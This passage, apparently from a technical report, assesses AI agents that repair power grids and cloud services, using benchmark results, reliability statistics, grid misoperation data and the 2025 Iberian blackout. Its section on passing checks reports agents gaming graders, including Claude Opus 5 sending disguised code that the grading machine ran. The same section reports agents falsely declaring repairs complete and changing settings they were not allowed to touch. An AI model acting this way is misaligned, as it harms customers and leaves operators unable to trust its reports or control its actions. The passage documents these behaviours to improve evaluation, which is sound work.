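The best-known grid tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which use a simulator called Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which had over 300 participants. The grid came from a standard test network with 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Each test simulated a week in five-minute steps. In one track, an automated opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. In the other, the mix of renewable and conventional generation differed from the mixes the agents had trained on.

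The simulated week ended early if any customer lost power, so the competition measured how well agents prevented blackouts, not how well they restored power afterwards. Rerouting power without overloading another line is central to both tasks.

An agent scored 0 if it did no better than doing nothing, 80 if it survived the week and −100 if the grid blacked out immediately. The organisers' rule-based expert system scored about 25. The winning agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, averaged 59 against the opponent and 51 with the unfamiliar energy mixes. Every agent failed to survive the same 9 of the 24 weeks in the first track and the same 7 of the 24 in the second. Almost all of the nine were in winter, when demand was high.

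Machine learning probably contributed less than these scores suggest. The runner-up in the second track scored 49 with a simple expert system that tried a list of 200 switching actions in the simulator. The top ten agents in both tracks, whether or not they used machine learning, all tested actions in the simulator before taking them.

The agents also had two advantages that control room operators lack. They saw the complete state of the grid at every step, and they tried out their moves on the same simulator that then calculated the result. Their predictions could therefore be wrong only about changes in supply, demand or the opponent's actions, not about the physics of the grid.

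The 2019 edition used a much smaller grid, with 20 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Researchers still work on grids of that size. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies a planning method modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero to a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines.

### Language models that repair grid faults

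Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, used language models to repair simulated power grids. A model proposes a plan. Other components then try it on a copy of the grid, check for new violations of voltage or line limits, and undo the plan if it made matters worse. They tested the system on three standard networks, the largest with 69 buses, in seven scenarios with up to 29 violations at once. In two scenarios, a fault had cut off part of the network.

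Four of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resolved every scenario. The two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. All six models are now old, and the test's design makes the perfect scores weaker evidence than they seem. Under the zero-failure rule, success on seven distinct scenarios would only establish an upper bound of about 35% on the probability of failure on demand. The study compared the models with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisation software to later work, so a solver might have done just as well. The planner could also add batteries at whichever buses it chose, which a control room usually can't do during an outage. Because the system undid harmful plans before scoring, the success rate doesn't measure how often the models proposed something unsafe.

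Much of the success may come from the chance to try again. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) includes a baseline in which a language model had one attempt at each of 39 simulated failures. The model fully repaired none of the failures on 14-bus and 57-bus networks, and 23% of those on a 30-bus network.

A newer test comes much closer to the feeder problem. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, start each case after protection equipment has isolated the fault, and the agent must decide which switches to operate and what further information to request. They built 800 cases and gave the agent each one in five versions. The fault stayed the same, but the information ranged from complete and accurate to sparse and often wrong. They measured the cost of an outage as the electricity that customers went without over four hours, with more weight on businesses than on homes.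 An agent's *regret* compares its cost with two others:

regret = (agent's cost − lowest cost found) / (cost of doing nothing − lowest cost found)

A regret of 0 means the agent matched the best plan an extensive search found, and 1 means it did no better than leaving the switches alone. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary capped the score at 1, so an agent that made things worse would also score 1.

All five language models had a median regret of 0, so each matched the best plan in at least half of its attempts. Mean regret ranged from 0.08 to 0.15. But in the worst 5% of attempts, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and 1 for two of the others. A utility that looked only at median regret would miss these failures.

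Conventional software did better than the language models. When the information was noisy, an idealised version of ordinary FLISR had a mean regret of 0.054 and a simple greedy rule 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

The study also counted unsafe proposals. A guard checked each switching action before it took effect and rejected 15,706 of them, of which 96% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The model with the lowest regret made 0.17 unsafe proposals per attempt, which would come to about 68 a year for a utility with 400 faults a year. None took effect, but the guard had access to the true state of the simulated grid, while a guard on a real feeder would have to rely on imperfect sensors.

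These five models were small (3 to 24 billion parameters) and far from the best available in 2026, so their error rates don't apply to current models. Current models may well still show the pattern of mostly perfect results and a few very bad ones, because the strongest models produce similar results on cloud systems.

### Repairing cloud services

Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, established the usual method for cloud tests. Both deploy an application on Kubernetes, the software that most cloud platforms use to run and restart programs, and then break the application. Their criteria for a successful repair were lenient. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIOpsLab counted a repair as successful if every service was up afterwards, and ITBench if the alert had cleared.

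By the spring of 2026, agents could solve most of these problems. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) reused 34 of them in *SREGym* and found that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83%. They then added harder ones, for a total of 90. They injected faults by, for example, changing a network port in a configuration file, deploying code with a bug, or making the operating system return errors when a program reads from disk. They tried to avoid injecting only symptoms, such as by running a tool that keeps killing a program, because the only fix would be to switch off the tool. In some runs they added noise by causing brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system.

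One of their test problems is a metastable failure. They configured a service to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, sent it 3,000 requests a second, and then briefly slowed the processors. All the requests timed out and were retried together, and the overload continued after the processors had recovered. On problems of this kind, agents usually found the trigger in the application, but none identified both of the interacting causes.

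Clark and colleagues score diagnosis and repair separately. A language model grades the agent's written diagnosis against a checklist of nine questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The best agents diagnosed 73% of failures and repaired 79%, but none did both on more than 61% of attempts. Agents repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes because a standard remedy happened to work and sometimes because they kept trying. They failed to repair 11% to 32% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly.

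Repairing a fault without understanding it is tolerable in a web shop, where restarting a healthy program does little harm. On a feeder, the equivalent is closing switches until the lights come on, which can send current into a fallen line. The combined figure is therefore better evidence about grids than the repair figure.

The scores also fell on unfamiliar failures. Without noise, the coding agent Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the reused problems but only 28% of the 13 problems with new kinds of fault. When the disk returned errors, agents blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk.

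Fu and colleagues published results for much stronger models in October 2026. They built 20 tasks on three business applications and gave each agent an hour. To pass, an agent had to bring service back within normal limits for three minutes of new traffic after it stopped work. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had to leave protected data and off-limits settings alone. The best configuration passed 64% of attempts. Averaged across reasoning-effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Among the models with five effort settings, more reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44% while more than doubling the cost per attempt.

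In 1,638 attempts, the agents carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those attempts still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often without clearing a backlog or duplicate records left by the fault. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, typically by making further changes after applying the correct fix.

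All of these tests present one incident at a time, but a storm or a major cloud outage can cause several at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at any time, and prompted the agent every two minutes to check the accumulated alerts. For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault. The best of ten methods scored 41 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping and locating. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and the one that reached 2.4% was a rule-based runbook with no language model.

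This result probably exaggerates the weakness of current AI. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models (Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) on a budget of under $8 a run, and the test removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent had only a few chances to act. But performance did seem to fall as the number of faults rose. One agent fully handled 17% of faults in runs with five faults, 7% in runs with ten and none in the full test, although the shorter runs also differed in other ways.

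| Test | Conditions | What counts as a repair | Best repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench problems from 2025, reused by Clark and colleagues | Mostly one fault, no noise | Fault gone, system healthy | 83% |
| All 90 SREGym problems, Clark and colleagues | One scenario at a time, no noise | Fault gone, system healthy | 79% |
| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | One incident, continuing traffic | Service recovers, repair lasts, nothing off-limits changed | 64% |
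| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults | Fault corrected before the test removes it | 2.4% |

The models, budgets and applications differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of stricter scoring. It does show that a claim such as "the agent repairs 80% of incidents" means little unless the test conditions are also stated.

### Average success and repeated success

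An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 99% per attempt, the chance is 95% for five in a row and 37% for a hundred. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts, alongside its average success rate.

Fu and colleagues estimate the chance that an agent would solve the same task five times in a row, averaged over the 20 tasks. The estimate is 33% for GPT-6 Astra, 27% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 18% for Claude Fable 5.1. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, its average success rate of 59% would imply only a 7% chance of five successes in a row. The estimate is higher because the model was consistent on some tasks. It passed three of the 20 on every attempt and failed four every time.

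The 7% figure still applies when an operator faces a varied series of faults. If five faults arrive, each drawn at random from the same 20 tasks, the chance that GPT-6 Astra repairs all five is 0.59⁵, or about 7%, however its successes are distributed among the tasks. If the same fault keeps recurring, the per-task figures apply instead.

If an agent always fails on one recognisable kind of fault, the operator can plan around this by excluding that kind from the agent's operating envelope and sending it to a person. Retrying won't help with such a fault, but a different model might. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of attempts at one of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, but it never solved another task that GPT-6 Astra always solved. Two agents from different developers could therefore cover more faults than either one alone, provided there is a way to tell which of them is right.

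A few repeated runs also provide only weak evidence of reliability. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a test of agents that study how grids respond to disturbances, six models each ran the same workflow ten times. Two succeeded every time, two succeeded nine times, one succeeded seven times and one never succeeded. Even for the models that succeeded every time, the results show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure on demand is below about 26%.

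### Harm to healthy systems

A recovery agent on continuous duty spends nearly all its time watching a system that needs no repair. If it checks a network every ten minutes, it makes 52,560 checks a year. If it wrongly acts on one healthy check in a thousand, it will make about 53 needless interventions a year, which is a lot for a utility with 400 real faults.

Benchmarks hardly test whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues compared the main cloud benchmarks, including their own, and found none that scores this on a live system. AIOpsLab has two problems with no fault, but it grades only whether the agent detects a fault. In ORCA-bench, 195 of the 1,079 cases have no fault, but the benchmark uses recorded data, so an agent can raise a false alarm but cannot act on it. Adding healthy cases to a live test would take little work, and they may be the most important missing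 cases for a system that acts without approval.

There is more evidence on damage to healthy parts of a faulty system. In 448 of the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. In 261 of the 439 such cases with detailed records, the setting belonged to a different subsystem from the fault.

Tian and colleagues measured harm to users directly by running the same schedule of faults with and without an agent and comparing how many requests failed or slowed down. With Kimi K2.5, four of the agents left users 24% to 51% worse off than having no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four agents left users 6% to 23% better off. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Even so, an operator that changes only an agent's model would be unwise to assume that the agent still does more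 good than harm. The rule-based runbook also left users 11% worse off, so automation without AI can do needless damage too.

### Passing the check without fixing the fault

A recovery agent judged by an alarm can succeed by silencing the alarm. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop that keeps restarting programs would pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing anything. In both AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can also find and switch off the program that injects the fault.

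In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading machine by writing a program and sending it disguised as ordinary data, which the machine then ran. Fu and colleagues blame the design of the task, because they had left out some of the instructions for submitting an answer. They have since fixed the problem, but an infrastructure operator could easily make the same mistake, and a control room gives an agent more opportunities to take shortcuts than a test cluster does.

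An agent can also pass an inadequate check without cheating. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent tested its repair in the brief interval before the fault returned and reported that it had resolved the fault. On tasks with several faults, agents that had made only part of the necessary repair declared the job complete in 549 of 595 cases. These look like mistakes rather than cheating, but the difference hardly matters to customers. Waiting, repeating the trigger and then testing again will catch both mistakes and cheating.

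Measuring deliberate cheating is harder, because someone has to judge intent from a transcript. When Fu and colleagues had four language models judge the same 2,272 attempts, Claude Opus 5 marked 15% as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra marked 68%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST has also found agents that solved test tasks by looking up information they would not have had in the real setting.

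Even rare cheating can undermine a claim of high reliability if the scoring program misses it. Suppose an agent completes 2,995 simulated recoveries with no recorded failure, which would normally support a probability of failure on demand below 0.001. If the agent cheated in 1% of them and the scoring program missed every case, about 30 of the recorded successes would be failures, and the true failure rate would be ten times the claimed limit. To support the claim, engineers need to inspect a sample of the successes by hand and use a check that the agent cannot see or alter, such as voltage readings from customers' own meters.

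### What a simulator can establish

Simulation is the only practical way to observe how AI operators handle a large number of rare events. Engineers can run a thousand ice storms, or repeat one storm a thousand times with a different line down in each. They can also compare two systems on exactly the same fault. Through such comparisons, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found that as information degraded, the performance of Meta's Llama 3.1 worsened more than that of Qwen 2.5-7B, with mean regret rising from 0.065 to 0.158 for Llama and from 0.060 to 0.089 for Qwen. Nobody can rerun a real outage with better sensors, or without the agent, to see what would have changed.

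A failure in simulation is also more informative than a success. An agent that overloads a line while handling a familiar fault with working tools is unlikely to do better in a real emergency, unless the test itself was flawed. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends treating a task that every agent fails as a sign that the task or its scoring may be broken. Fu and colleagues check for flawed tasks by confirming that a prepared solution passes each one and that doing nothing fails it.

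Success in these tests transfers less well to real systems, for three reasons. The first is that engineers can only inject faults they have thought of. This limit applies even to Tian and colleagues, who were about as careful as anyone has been. They drew from a catalogue of 700 faults and matched the mix to the causes of real incidents at a large cloud provider.

The simulated physics may also be wrong. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary assume that the three phases of each line carry equal loads, which real feeders often don't, and they do not check whether protective devices would still detect a short circuit after the agent has rearranged the network. They conclude that their results support evaluation rather than autonomous operation. Cloud tests have less of this problem because the software under repair is real, but a test cluster is far smaller than a production platform.

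The third reason is that simulated telemetry failures are usually milder than real ones. In FLARE's "stale" setting, the agent receives readings labelled as 45 minutes old, but the simulator takes them from the present state of the grid. In a real outage, the danger is an old reading that looks current. Incident-Arena keeps the agent's monitoring tools running throughout, whereas a serious outage may disable them too. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey power systems, communication networks and two other fields, and identify mismatches between benchmark tests and what operators require.

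A rough calculation shows how much the gap matters. Suppose simulated tests support a pfd of p for the faults that the simulator represents, and a share u of real demands falls outside it. If the agent might fail on all of those, its pfd in operation could be as high as

(1 − u)p + u

With p at 0.001 and u at 2%, the result is about 0.021. Running ten times as many simulated faults might lower p to 0.0001, but the result would still be about 0.020. Beyond a certain point, more simulation barely changes the result, and effort is better spent on reducing or measuring u.

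### Replayed incidents and real hardware

Engineers can make simulated tests more realistic by replaying past incidents from recorded data and by connecting real equipment to the simulator.

Replay has a serious weakness as a test of the agent because the record shows only what happened after the operators' decisions. If the agent opens a different switch, engineers have to go back to the simulator to calculate the consequences. Clark and colleagues raise a related objection to recorded snapshots, that an agent working from one can't probe the system and see how it responds. Shadow operation on live data has the same limitation. Well-known incidents may also appear in a model's training data, along with the published explanation of what went wrong.

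Replay works much better as a test of the simulator. Engineers can take past incidents in order, enter the starting conditions and the operators' actual commands, and check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded voltages, alarms and outages. If it reproduces 149 incidents in a row, the zero-failure rule supports a u below 2% at 95% confidence. Together with 2,995 simulated recoveries, that would support a pfd in operation below about 0.021. The overall confidence would be at least 90%, because either of the two bounds might be wrong. A utility with 400 routine faults a year collects 149 incidents in under five months. The regional operator has only 12 major events a year, so testing the simulator on these events, which matter most, would take more than 12 years of good records. Its grid will have changed in that time, and the records are likely to be least complete for the worst events,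 when sensors were down.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real devices, such as relays and switch controllers, to a computer that simulates the rest of the grid in real time. It can expose problems that equations leave out, such as a relay that responds late or two devices that process the same message differently. This is valuable for testing an AI recovery agent because an electrically sound plan can still fail if its commands arrive out of order.

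But the real relay responds to currents that the simulator has calculated. If the model wrongly assumes balanced phases, even a relay that works correctly will respond to the wrong current. Hardware tests also run in real time, so 2,995 four-hour restorations would occupy one test bench for about 16 months. Engineers will probably have to test a few hundred well-chosen cases on hardware and run the bulk of the tests in software. Neither method tests faults that nobody has recorded or imagined.

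## The record of automatic protection and restoration on power grids

Utilities have run automatic restoration on real feeders for more than a decade, and automatic protection for far longer. Their records include faults that no test engineer thought of and that a simulation would therefore leave out. None of these findings comes from testing AI, because the restoration schemes, relays and load-shedding devices all followed rules or calculations that engineers wrote in advance. Any lesson drawn from them needs a separate argument that it applies to an AI recovery agent.

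### Savings on local feeders

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 review has some of the most detailed public figures. Across the 266 operations at the five utilities it covered, automation cut the number of customers who lost power for more than five minutes by 45% and the total minutes of interruption by about half.

| Outage | Customers interrupted, estimate without automation | Customers interrupted, actual | Customer-minutes, estimate without automation | Customer-minutes, actual |
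|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole feeder | 255,000 | 161,000 | 18.3 million | 9.0 million |
| Part of a feeder | 207,000 | 93,000 | 17.5 million | 8.7 million |
| All | 462,000 | 254,000 | 35.8 million | 17.7 million |

The review's summary gives larger totals of 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes saved. The 38 million can't be right if the detailed figures are, because it exceeds the total minutes of interruption estimated without automation. The percentages match the detailed figures, so the real savings were probably about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes.

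Nobody can observe the outage that would have happened without the automation, so the utilities compared each real outage with "estimated outcomes without FLISR". The review's analysis chapter gives no formula for the estimate. The number of customers beyond a fault is fairly easy to read off a map of the feeder, but the figure for minutes depends on a judgement of how long a crew would have taken to drive out and switch by hand. If the utilities overestimated the minutes without automation by a fifth, the true reduction was about 41%, which would still be a large benefit.

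The comparison between automatic and operator-approved switching is less reliable. The utilities estimated that without automation, the average interrupted customer would have waited 89 minutes in the automatic group and 65 minutes in the operator-approved group. These were different outages on different feeders, mostly at different companies, so differences between the feeders may explain part of the gap in results. The utilities also chose where to install the equipment. Duke Energy looked at outage histories and Pepco Holdings chose its worst-performing feeders, so an ordinary feeder would probably gain less.

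The biggest gap for a reliability claim is that the analysis counts the 266 times a scheme acted but not the faults where a scheme should have acted and didn't. Nobody can calculate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) without that count. Such failures were possible. NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility, found several places where its radio network could not reach the switches, and battery failures were among the most common maintenance problems.

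NSTAR gathered evidence in a sensible order. It first ran all 166 of its automatic loops with operator approval, then in 2013 let them act without it. An infrastructure operator could introduce an AI recovery agent the same way, and the approval stage would produce a record of rejected plans.

Automatic restoration also helps in bad weather. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Grid Investments Improve Grid Reliability, Resilience, and Storm Response* (2014) reports that three utilities restored service faster during major storms and sent out fewer trucks. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, also found improvements in storms from minor to major. Utilities have kept building these schemes. PPL Electric in Pennsylvania, which serves more than 1.4 million homes and businesses, uses restoration software from GE Digital, according to Power Magazine.

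### How often protection operates wrongly

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid, tracks *misoperations*, in which a protection system trips equipment it should have left alone, trips too slowly, or fails to trip at all. NERC divides the number of misoperations by the total number of protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025).

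WECC, the body responsible for the western region, recorded 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. In the north-central region, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* (Bernhagen) projected a similar rate for 2025. So roughly one in twenty automatic operations is wrong, even though engineers have been refining the equipment for generations. Comparisons between an AI recovery agent and conventional automation should use that figure rather than assume that conventional automation makes no errors.

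The misoperation rate counts both failures to trip and unnecessary trips, so it is not a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of NERC's data, found that unnecessary trips, which occur when there is no demand on the relay, were by far the leading category. If only five of WECC's 53 misoperations were failures to trip, the pfd would be about 0.4%, a tenth of the published rate. An operator should measure the two kinds of error separately for an AI recovery agent, as failures per demand and as unnecessary actions per year of monitoring a healthy system.

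Misoperations are far more common in serious events. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports NERC's count that 34 of 60 transmission-related events (57%) involved a misoperation in 2024, down from 46 of 70 (66%) in 2023. Misoperations probably make many serious events worse, and NERC has long held that they aggravated most cascading outages. But these percentages don't show that misoperations cause most serious events, because a serious event also contains many operations. With 16 independent operations and a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 56%.

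NERC credited the fall between the two years to task forces, workshops and analysis. That is premature, because with samples this small a difference of that size would occur by chance about three times in ten. NERC's *2023 State of Reliability* (2023) offers better evidence of progress, describing a downward trend in the number, rate and impact of misoperations over a longer period.

WECC's data for the quarter include a denominator, unlike anecdotes about a relay that saved a city or blacked one out. If the operations were independent, the data support a range of about 3.3% to 5.6% for the underlying rate at 95% confidence. Engineers can compare the rate with last year's or another region's, and outsiders can check whether a claimed improvement is larger than chance would explain. The count also includes routine successes and embarrassing failures, which vendors' case studies tend to omit.

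Misoperation counts depend on equipment owners recognising and reporting their own errors, so a difference between regions may partly reflect who investigates more carefully. A rate also doesn't show what went wrong. NERC (2026) planned to publish, by the end of 2026, the first of a series of annual reports analysing individual misoperations in detail for protection engineers.

The most serious limitation is that a protection system can meet every definition of correct operation in the count and still do no good, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

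### Ninety seconds in Iberia

On 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. Engineers from unaffected countries led the panel, though ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also lists members from the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The panel found no single cause and described the event as the first blackout in Europe driven by rising voltage.

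Voltage on a grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded. Reactive power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so operators have to control voltage close to where the problem is.

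The trouble began half an hour earlier, with two periods of oscillation in power and voltage. Operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some of the equipment that holds voltage down. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, partly because the same power now flowed over more lines and each carried less. The operators were following an agreed protocol, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* concludes that other countries should check their own planned responses for side effects. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and transmission voltages were within limits.

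| Time | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW | They absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW | Another 165 megavars of absorption disappeared |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz tripped, losing 727 MW | Voltage rose further |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces tripped, losing 928 MW | Voltage rose sharply across the south |
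| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | Frequency fell and automatic load shedding acted | The collapse continued |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | The failure did not spread into Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected | Iberia was isolated and dark |

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes three large losses that came to 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. By the end, Spain alone had lost 25,638 MW, according to Power Peak Digest.

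A rule about reactive power linked the losses. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, regardless of voltage. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighbouring plants and their protection tripped them as well. Each trip also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

Just before the first large trip, the transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. Albustami and Taha (2025) point out in *The Iberian Blackout*, since revised to include the panel's findings, that the relays measured a different voltage, either inside the plants or on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. Control room operators therefore saw a voltage that looked safe while the voltages at the relays were approaching their limits. Many plants also had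 protection settings that differed from the requirements, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

Some of these trips were misoperations in NERC's sense, while others correctly protected equipment from dangerous voltage. Both kinds drove the cascade, because each relay protected its own plant and had no information about how a trip would affect the next plant.

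### Load shedding that worked and did not help

Automatic load shedding protects a grid that is short of generation. When power stations fail, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. Relays then disconnect whole districts until demand matches supply again. Cutting off those districts is harsh, but it is usually better than a blackout of the whole grid.

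On 28 April the relays disconnected customers between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. Frequency was falling and the grid was short of generation because high voltage was tripping power stations. Disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. Motors in homes and factories absorb reactive power, and they stop absorbing it when they are disconnected. The lines that served them also carry less current and start to produce reactive power. Higher voltage trips more generators, the frequency falls further, and the relays disconnect more customers.

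Bialek concludes that load shedding made the overvoltage worse. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the Spanish government's inquiry found in June 2025 that load shedding may have contributed to the surge because it responded to the drop in generation and not to voltage. The ENTSO-E panel's summary of causes is consistent with both findings, since it includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by load as well as by generators. However, Bialek adds that, according to the investigation, blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

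The panel confirmed that the defence plans had performed as the requirements demanded. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* calls this perhaps the report's most sobering finding, and it is easy to see why. An inspector who checked every relay against its specification would have passed the scheme both the day before the blackout and the day after. In a count of operations and misoperations, the relays that disconnected customers as the collapse accelerated would go down as successes. (Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, could vouch only for the transmission level. Red Eléctrica (2025) lacked the information to assess load shedding on local networks.)

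Designers had built the defence around frequency, so its record of handling generation shortfalls gave no information about an overvoltage cascade. Europe's incident classification scale also failed to capture the problem. It counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16, so the high voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal did not qualify as a voltage incident in either country. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026) reproduces the panel's section on the classification.

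Local networks had also changed since engineers planned the load shedding. A district with many rooftop solar panels may be exporting power at midday, so disconnecting it removes generation along with demand. Load shedding had therefore become less certain to serve its original purpose of balancing supply and demand, even though the relays still worked. The panel recommended that load-shedding schemes leave such districts connected.

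One automatic defence worked fully. Protection devices cut the lines between France and Spain within seconds, faster than control room operators could have made the decision, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

### Voltage equipment that people could not switch in time

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These large coils absorb reactive power when operators connect them to the grid. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's total reactor capacity was in service. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time, because each connection needed a decision and some processing. They had switched some of the unconnected reactors off earlier that day during the oscillations, when voltage was swinging low.

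Manual switching helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. But the first large trip came less than a minute after the final rise began, and the panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek. The panel recommended that grid operators automate theirs.

It is hard to say how much automatic reactors alone would have achieved. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But Albustami and Taha also cite the panel's finding that in the last 38 seconds, only faster, continuous control by generators, power electronics and direct-current links could have limited the voltage. Automatic reactors would probably have had to act before then. They would also have needed a delay, because the earlier oscillations repeated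 every two to five seconds and a reactor without one might have switched in and out with each swing. A ten-second delay would have taken up about a sixth of the minute available.

Spain was also short of continuous voltage control. Only ten conventional power stations were providing it that day, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants stood. Some generators broke a rule requiring their reactive output to match its target at least 75% of the time, but they faced no financial penalty. Wind and solar plants could have helped, since their electronics can adjust reactive power in either direction, but Spain's rules did not require them to. Portugal's rules did for plants above one megawatt, and Portugal had no voltage problem until the collapse of Spain's grid brought down its own. Portugal also keeps its grid to a lower maximum voltage, so its rules for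 wind and solar plants may not fully explain the difference.

The failed load shedding is evidence against automatic defences, but the lack of automatic control on the reactors is evidence for installing more, and both deserve equal weight. Load shedding acted within seconds but responded to the wrong quantity. The reactors could have acted on the right one, voltage, but people had to connect them. Neither remedy needs AI. A rule that connects a reactor when voltage stays too high for a few seconds is about as simple as the recloser that waits before it restores a feeder.

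Better warning might have helped too. Albustami and Taha built a tool that uses the present state of a grid to calculate what the voltage at each plant's relay would be after a possible next trip or switching action, before slower controls can respond. It uses physical equations and no learned model. In their simulations, which included a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the tool flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays take to act. It never marked a plant as safe that then tripped in that period. Missing data would have limited the tool on the real Spanish grid, because operators could not see many of the relay settings and voltages it needs. It can only mark plants without that data as unknown.

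### Restarting two countries

After a total blackout, most power stations can't restart by themselves, because their pumps and controls need electricity. A *black start* begins with a station that can, often a hydroelectric one. Engineers use that station to supply a small area, add customers and generators at a matching pace, and then connect the separately powered areas. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring country whose grid is still running.

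Spain and Portugal used both methods. Portugal restored its grid by 00:22, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain restored its transmission grid by about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Balkan Green Energy News reports that Spain was meeting nearly half of demand by 22:00 and 99.95% by 07:00 the next day. Most observers thought this was quick for a collapse of this size.

However, black starts failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, and engineers had to supply those areas from their neighbours. Some units that should have been able to start without outside power did not. Some islands were hard to keep stable because solar plants that nobody could control reconnected by themselves. Telephone systems also failed at local network companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The failure rate can't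 be calculated without a count of the successful attempts, but failures in six areas in one night suggest that it was not small.

Power lines from France and Morocco made up for these failures. The French border had disconnected automatically and quickly enough to keep the French grid running, so that grid could supply power for a largely manual recovery hours later. If France had blacked out too, the recovery would have depended much more on the black-start stations.

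The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and 24 hours of voice communication that works without public telecom networks. Tests at that interval would reveal a station that can't start at all, but they would provide little evidence of how reliably a working station starts. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a station's probability of failure on demand is below 0.1 takes 29 consecutive successes, or 87 years at one test every three years. Testing thirty stations would produce enough successes in a single three-year round, but the result would apply only to the average across all thirty.

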